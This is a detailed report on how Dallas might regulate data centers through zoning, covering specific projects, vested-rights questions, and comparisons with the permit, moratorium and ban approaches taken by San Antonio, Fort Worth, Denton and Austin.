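Governor Abbott's approach put him at odds with President Trump, according to *What to know about data center development in Dallas* (Dearmore, 2026). Data centers also became an issue in the governor's race. *'People are big mad in Texas'* (Rains, 2026) reported that Democratic nominee Gina Hinojosa challenged Abbott's data center policies at a Dallas press conference on October 13.

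It is unclear what the next governor or the 2027 legislature will propose for city zoning of data centers. The regular session runs from January 12 to May 31, so if Dallas votes in late March, legislators could respond to the new rules within weeks. However, most Texas laws take effect in September unless they pass by a two-thirds vote.

The legislature has already overridden city zoning for housing. Senate Bill 840 of 2025, which added to the Texas Legislature's *Chapter 211. Municipal Zoning Authority*, requires many large cities to allow apartments on land zoned for offices, shops or warehouses. A similar bill could make data centers a by-right use in industrial districts, where any SUP requirement Dallas had would then have no effect. Public anger about power and water makes such a bill harder to pass than it would have been a few years ago. Legislators could instead set statewide noise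 or water standards stricter than the city's.

### Market Hall and the Equinix building

The two best-known data center projects in Dallas are at very different stages.

| Project | Known filings | Rules most likely to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Equinix building on Mockingbird Lane | State registration in November 2025, with a listed start in February 2026 | Old |
| Crow Holdings, first building (70 MW) | Zoning-confirmation requests and a building permit of unknown purpose | Old, if the developer files before the council votes |
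| Crow Holdings, later buildings (up to 175 MW) | No separate filing reported | New, unless an earlier filing covers the whole campus |

Crow Holdings (2026) announced its campus in January, seven months before the five members' memo. The company has owned the site, about 40 acres along Stemmons Freeway, for decades. It is developing the first building with CleanArc Data Centers on a vacant lot and expects to deliver it in late 2027. The site is close to the Infomart, a building where many networks connect, which helps explain why the developer would build in central Dallas when rural land is much cheaper.

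Stegall reported in *Dallas Market Hall could be demolished for data center project* (2026) that the land is zoned MU-3, a mixed-use category, and that the project needs no council approval. City records showed requests in April and July 2026 to confirm the zoning, along with a building permit valid through December 2027. The permit's purpose is unknown.

The zoning requests probably don't create vested rights. A Dallas zoning verification letter states a property's current zoning and comes with a copy of the district's regulations, according to the City of Dallas' *Permit Center*. It doesn't authorize construction, and nobody needs one to build. Crow could argue that its requests included a development plan, but only if they described the project in some detail.

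The building permit matters much more. Its expiration date fits the planned delivery of the first building, so it may cover part of that work. If so, the building would be subject to the rules in effect on the date of the permit application. But the owner of a 66-year-old exhibition hall could need a permit for many other reasons, such as repairing the roof, and the city would not learn of a planned data center from a roof permit.

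The construction schedule suggests that the new category will not apply to Crow's first building. The Equinix building has a listed schedule of 600 days. At that pace, Crow would have needed to start by about May 10, 2026, to finish by the end of 2027. Crow could start later if it built faster, but to finish in late 2027 it would realistically have to file plans before a council vote in March.

It is less clear whether new rules could reach the remaining 175 megawatts. Crow could say that the campus is one project, with one owner and a dedicated substation, so the first building's application protects the rest. The city could answer that an application for one 70-megawatt building gave no fair notice of the others. A press release describing 245 megawatts doesn't count as a filing. CleanArc was also still master-planning the campus when it announced its role, according to Pipeline's *CleanArc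 Data Centers Selected to Lead Development*, which helps the city's argument if Crow filed only for the first building.

Crow could remove most of the doubt by filing a plat or development plan for all 40 acres before the council votes. There is no report that it has done so. If it filed in February 2027, any expiration date Dallas set for a dormant project could be no earlier than February 2032, which might leave enough time to build the entire campus.

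Market Hall is probably part of a later phase, if it is part of the campus at all. The Dallas Focal includes the hall in the campus property, while CoStar News' *Crow Holdings weighs future of storied Market Hall in Dallas* (2026) calls the data center "nearby" and says the owner is still considering uses for the hall. Both accounts could be right if Crow has chosen the vacant lot for the data center but hasn't decided what to do with the rest of the property. CandysDirt reported that the hall has held its last event, but that the neighboring World Trade Center and the rest of the wholesale complex are outside the redevelopment.

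State rules may also affect the phases differently. Senate Bill 6 of 2025 set connection standards for customers that need at least 75 megawatts at a single site. The first building alone needs slightly less than that, but the full campus needs far more. Crow Holdings described its power as "secured" in January, before Abbott ordered the audits, and it is unclear whether they have delayed the project.

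The Equinix building is much further along. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation registered the project, DA12-1, on November 19, 2025, and lists an owner's address in Redwood City, California, where Equinix has its headquarters. The registered cost is $542.8 million, while CandysDirt reported $836 million. The larger figure may include equipment or later phases, and the "-1" in the project's name suggests there could be more than one phase.

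That registration is for a state review of access for people with disabilities, so it doesn't create vested rights against the city. But the listed construction start was February 19, 2026, almost six months before the memo. If work began on time, Equinix must have applied for city permits before then, and the old rules would govern the building. They would apply even though the building is due to open in October 2027, after the new category could take effect.

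The council could still influence a second phase at the Mockingbird site. An addition would probably need to meet the new rules if Equinix's original application described only the four-story building, but the old rules could cover the addition if the application described a larger campus. Staff can check this in the city's permit files before they finish the draft, and they could do the same for Crow.

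## How other Texas cities have used the same powers

Other Texas cities have already tried most of the options open to Dallas. San Antonio's council now votes on every new data center. Fort Worth's council put aside written standards and began working toward a pause, and Austin's council wants to ban large facilities. It is too early to know how these measures will affect construction, but the cities' experience shows how long each approach takes and which projects it misses.

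### San Antonio requires a vote on each project

On October 29, 2026, San Antonio's council voted 9–2 to require its approval for every future data center, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *San Antonio City Council pulls the plug on by-right data centers* (2026). Until then, developers could build data centers by right. *All data centers built in San Antonio now must receive City Council approval* (Koithan, 2026) called the rules the city's first significant restrictions on the industry. The measure also limits where and how developers can build.

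The permit works much like a specific use permit (SUP) in Dallas, with a Zoning Commission hearing before the council decides. Sundeen reported that the developer needs the council's permission before starting construction.

Neighbors may gain some power too. State law requires a three-fourths council vote to approve a zoning change that neighbors have formally protested, and Texas cities generally apply the same rule to permits for single sites. If San Antonio does so here, three of its eleven council members could block a protested project, compared with four of fifteen in Dallas.

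San Antonio took a year to use the same powers. Councilmember Ric Galvan, whose west side district already has 11 data centers, asked for a policy review in October 2025, according to the City of San Antonio's *Data Centers UDC Amendments*. In March 2026 Amin Tohmaz, head of the city's Development Services Department, recommended waiting for the regular five-year update of the development code, due to start in January 2027. Mayor Gina Ortiz Jones wanted to move sooner, saying "These companies are not waiting on our timelines," according to KSAT's *San Antonio City Council looks to zoning to manage data center growth* (2026).

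In April a San Antonio council committee backed requiring permits for all new data centers, according to the city's *District 6 Calls for Feedback on Proposed Data Center Regulations* (2026). A milder draft that staff presented on August 25 would have kept data centers in industrial or commercial districts, at least 500 feet from homes, schools, hospitals and assisted living facilities. It would also have barred them from the recharge zone of the Edwards Aquifer, where water seeps into the ground and refills the city's main underground supply. According to San Antonio Report (2026), the council would have voted only on projects that could not meet those requirements.

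Nine weeks later the council made all of them subject to its vote. The Zoning Commission was scheduled to take up the amendments on October 20 and the council on October 29, nine days later. Dallas's parking amendment took about eight weeks to get from commission to council.

There is no report yet of a data center going through the new process, so nobody knows how often the council will say no.

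### Objections to deciding case by case

When permits are decided case by case, a company has to secure a site, pay for design work and pursue a grid connection before it knows whether the council will approve the project. Meeting every written standard doesn't guarantee approval. Lenders and customers dislike that uncertainty, and some companies will choose a suburb with fixed rules.

Councilwoman Misty Spears made the economic argument for data centers in August, though she was opposing a moratorium, not the permit. In a statement, the City of San Antonio's *District 9 Councilwoman Opposes Data Center Moratorium*, she said that a city with a large budget deficit should welcome the chance to expand its tax base. She added that local data centers account for 0.1 percent of the drinking water that the San Antonio Water System (SAWS) supplies, less than the utility loses through leaking pipes.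 That figure excludes any recycled water they use, as well as the water that proposed data centers would use. Her economic argument is weaker against permits, because the council can still approve projects that bring in money, though the city would lose the same revenue if the council refused most of them.

Representatives of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers told the council that a single data center could employ 200 to 600 of their members for several years, San Antonio Report wrote. That argument appealed to council members on both the left and the right, including Teri Castillo, who had signed a memo calling for a temporary moratorium.

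Residents have a different reason to be wary of case-by-case approval. A permit hearing protects a neighborhood best when its residents can attend, hire an acoustic engineer and organize a protest, whereas fixed standards protect people who can't do any of that. GEAA and Public Citizen supported permits but also asked San Antonio to toughen the permit requirements and remove general commercial land from the eligible districts, evidently because they didn't want to depend entirely on the council's judgment.

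One advantage of the permit is that the council can act before everyone agrees on a distance. At an August meeting, data center supporters wanted less than 500 feet and critics wanted more. Both groups asked for a study of how the buildings affect neighborhoods. With a permit, the council can require 300 feet for a quiet building and 1,000 for a noisy one, but it will need evidence to defend the difference.

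### Why San Antonio's permit rule beat a moratorium

San Antonio's council also considered a moratorium. Castillo, Galvan and Ivalis Meza Gonzalez had asked for one in a three-signature memo (City of San Antonio, *City Council Discusses Moratorium on Data Center Construction*, 2026). Harman's *Data Center Moratorium Proposal Squeaks Forward in San Antonio* (2026) contrasted the divided council with Fort Worth's unanimous one. Members were to decide in September whether to start the process, and there is no report that a moratorium took effect.

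A moratorium would have accomplished little by the time the council could adopt one. If the city had published notice on August 25, the council could not have adopted a moratorium before November 21, more than three weeks after it passed the permanent rule. Tohmaz also told members that a moratorium would exempt projects already negotiating for utility service, and there were at least 12 of those. The city had at least 23 data centers, according to the San Antonio Current, so the exempt projects alone could increase the total by about half.

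To get around this, GEAA and Public Citizen asked the city to stop approving plats, and its water and electric utilities to stop signing service agreements, until the new rules took effect. This would have kept more projects from locking in the old rules, but it would also effectively have been a moratorium. Dallas officials may get the same request this winter and would have good reason to reject it.

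Tohmaz said San Antonio's development code could address noise and light from data centers but not how much water and power they use. Galvan therefore urged the boards of CPS Energy and SAWS, the city-owned power and water utilities, to act on their own. Dallas owns its water utility but not its power utility, and its staff are trying to fill the same gap with a cooling requirement in the zoning draft. Fort Worth has put a cooling requirement outside its zoning rules.

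### Fort Worth's rejected draft

Fort Worth started with written standards. On July 8, 2026, its Zoning Commission voted 7–4 against a staff proposal to allow data centers only on industrial land, subject to new rules. KERA News' *Zoning commissioners deny data center rules, return ordinance to Fort Worth City Council* described the main ones:

- Data centers would have to be at least 250 feet from homes.
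- Standby generators would have to be at least 300 feet from homes, with screens or covers.
- Rooftop cooling equipment would need an acoustic barrier as tall as the equipment or up to one and a half times its height.
- Cryptocurrency mining would be illegal in data centers.

These are more specific than anything Dallas staff have proposed, but commissioners thought they were too weak or too vague. Matt McCoy called the work "insufficient at this time." Charles Edmonds wanted the city to concentrate on larger data centers and to study how noise varies with size. The text on cryptocurrency didn't match the city's presentation, and a city attorney had to help explain that the ban was meant to be total.

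Residents asked for much more. Ambika Sharma, a community organizer, wanted a mile between data centers and places such as homes and hospitals. Lydia Faith of the advocacy group Tarrant4Change wanted them only in heavy industrial districts, though she also pointed out that the city's historically Black and Hispanic neighborhoods already have a lot of industry. Her proposal could put more data centers near those neighborhoods.

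### What the delay in Fort Worth costs

The day after the commission's vote, a majority of the council called for a moratorium, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Fort Worth to consider starting lengthy data center moratorium process* (2026). City manager Jay Chapa then took the zoning, noise and incentive proposals off the August 11 agenda. Councilmember Elizabeth Beck said she wanted the rules "right over rushed," with time to consult experts and hear from the public. She suggested following the process the city used for its gas drilling ordinance, and said the goal was regulation, since a moratorium is only temporary.

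Mayor Mattie Parker worried that the city would spend at least five months without stricter rules, an estimate that assumed the council could vote on a moratorium in December. That vote is now due in February, more than seven months after the commission rejected the draft. Even if a moratorium passes, the council would still have to write and adopt the stricter rules.

The gap matters more in Fort Worth than it would in Dallas. Fort Worth exempts industrial districts from its maximum sound levels, according to the City of Fort Worth, while Dallas already has noise limits where industrial land meets homes. Caleb Roberts, director of the environmental group Downwinders at Risk, feared that developers would rush to file before the pause began, according to KERA News' *Data center moratorium takes first steps after Fort Worth City Council's unanimous vote*. In November the city listed one data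 center under construction and four proposed within its limits. A moratorium exempts projects already in progress, so it may not cover the ones that led residents to ask for it.

The council adopted two other rules on August 11 that took less time. It voted 10–1 to require applicants for predevelopment and building permits to prove that the Public Utility Commission of Texas and ERCOT have approved their grid connection. Many developers probably can't supply that proof until the state finishes the audits Governor Abbott ordered, so the requirement may slow construction sooner than the moratorium does. However, a developer could argue that it amounts to an unlawful pause.

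The other rule covers cooling. Fort Worth's water utility now requires closed-loop cooling systems at all new data centers in its service area, under its design criteria for water connections. The city estimates that a closed-loop data center uses 300,000 to 1 million gallons a month per 100 acres, compared with 4 to 6 million for one with evaporative cooling and about 2 million for houses on the same acreage.

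Dallas could adopt a similar utility rule without waiting for its zoning amendment. The rule might also apply to some projects that developers have already filed, because the state law on vested rights exempts rules on utility connections. Fort Worth estimates large water savings, though a closed-loop data center there still uses some water.

### The advisory commission's report

The council also voted 10–1 in August to create the Data Center & Infrastructure Commission. Mike Slattery, an environmental scientist at Texas Christian University, was its nonvoting chair. Its 11 voting members included Sharma, a Sierra Club official and an executive of the data center company QTS. They met six times in September and October, and the city scheduled their report to the council for November 10.

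The commission made 19 nonbinding recommendations. Eight would continue what the city already does, five build on the June staff proposals and six are new. Its recommended distance from homes is 350 feet, 100 feet more than in the July draft. The distance increases for taller buildings, which partly addresses the complaint that the draft treated all data centers alike.

Some of the new recommendations cover effects that ordinary standards miss. The commission wants a pilot study of low-frequency noise at existing data centers. This would be useful to Dallas too, because A-weighted limits understate the deep hum that Joppa residents describe. The commission also recommends profiling the community around each proposed project and examining the cumulative burden on neighborhoods citywide.

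The commission's cooling standard would allow some supplemental adiabatic cooling, which chills incoming air by evaporating water, if the water came from on-site storage and required no extra capacity from the utility. This is a sensible compromise for very hot afternoons, when dry cooling is least efficient, but Dallas's draft may not allow it.

The extra months produced better proposals, but Fort Worth was already doing 13 of the 19 or had proposed them in some form by June. The council could have adopted the staff standards in August and strengthened them after the commission reported. Developers who file during the delay can lock in the older industrial rules, which are weaker than the staff standards. Members who favored waiting could argue that developers would otherwise have locked in the staff standards before the council strengthened them, and that a council rarely returns to a subject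 soon after passing an ordinance.

Fort Worth held the first moratorium hearing on November 10. The next hearing and the first reading are set for January 12, 2027. The city's calendar lists the final vote for February 23, though the city also gives a tentative date of February 16. Nine of the eleven council members would have to vote yes. If the moratorium passes on February 23, it would end on May 24, or on August 22 with an extension.

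### Denton, Lewisville and Austin

Denton has taken a similar approach with its 90-day pause. Six of the seven council members voted in favor, the minimum needed for a moratorium. There is no report that the pause has begun.

Lewisville, a suburb northwest of Dallas, requires two hearings for data centers. The closest equivalent in Dallas is a specific use permit (SUP), which also requires two hearings.

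Austin's city council told staff to prepare binding regulations by the end of 2026 that define which data centers the city allows and prohibits, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council votes to regulate data centers*. Members want to ban larger facilities and to define the limit "as aggressively as possible." In the meantime, an amendment by Mayor Kirk Watson requires staff to tell the council about any request for more than 20 megawatts of power or 85 million gallons of water a year.

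Those thresholds trigger a notice to the council and do not yet set the size of a banned data center. They are still a useful model for Dallas, whose draft sorts data centers only by floor area. At 100 watts per square foot, a 20-megawatt data center would occupy 200,000 square feet, well inside the second of Dallas's four size classes. With evaporative cooling, the 30-megawatt data center in the earlier example would use roughly 100 million gallons of water a year at full load and exceed both thresholds.

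A ban on large facilities would be easier to defend in court than San Marcos's citywide ban, because developers could still build smaller ones. Austin would need to explain why it chose that size cutoff. There is no report that its council has adopted the final rules, and the deadline is less than a month away.

Even a total ban applies only within city limits. The Texas Tribune reported that developers have proposed at least two data centers in unincorporated parts of Hays County, around San Marcos. A Dallas ban would probably send some projects to nearby suburbs such as Red Oak, where Dallas officials would have no say over them.

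### Where the Dallas draft fits

The Dallas staff draft most resembles the by-right standards in Fort Worth's July proposal and San Antonio's August one. Neither proposal became law in that form. Fort Worth's commissioners rejected theirs, largely because they wanted stricter and clearer rules, and San Antonio's council decided to vote on every project. Dallas has had less public conflict over data centers than some other cities, so its draft may pass more easily, but it will probably still face pressure to be stricter.

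Dallas could combine the approaches by letting small data centers proceed by right under firm standards and requiring an SUP for the largest ones. The Dallas row in the table describes the draft as of early December, before staff had decided whether any projects would need an SUP.

| Approach | Texas example | Speed | Council discretion over each project | Certainty for builders | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
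| By-right rules with standards | Fort Worth's July draft | Ten weeks planned from presentation to vote, but the council put it off | Low | High | Low |
| Case-by-case permits | San Antonio | A year from request to vote | High | Low | Low to moderate, mainly over refusals |
| Moratorium | Fort Worth and Denton | At least three months to adopt, and more than six in Fort Worth | None, because new applications stop | Low until the council adopts permanent rules | Moderate, mainly over procedure |
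| Ban | San Marcos, and Austin's plan for large facilities | Similar to other zoning changes | None, unless the council changes the code | High, because the answer is no | Highest for a citywide ban |
| Dallas staff draft | By right for some projects, with added standards for others | Late March 2027 at about the earliest | Low, unless the city adds an SUP | High, once staff define who must meet which standards | Low |
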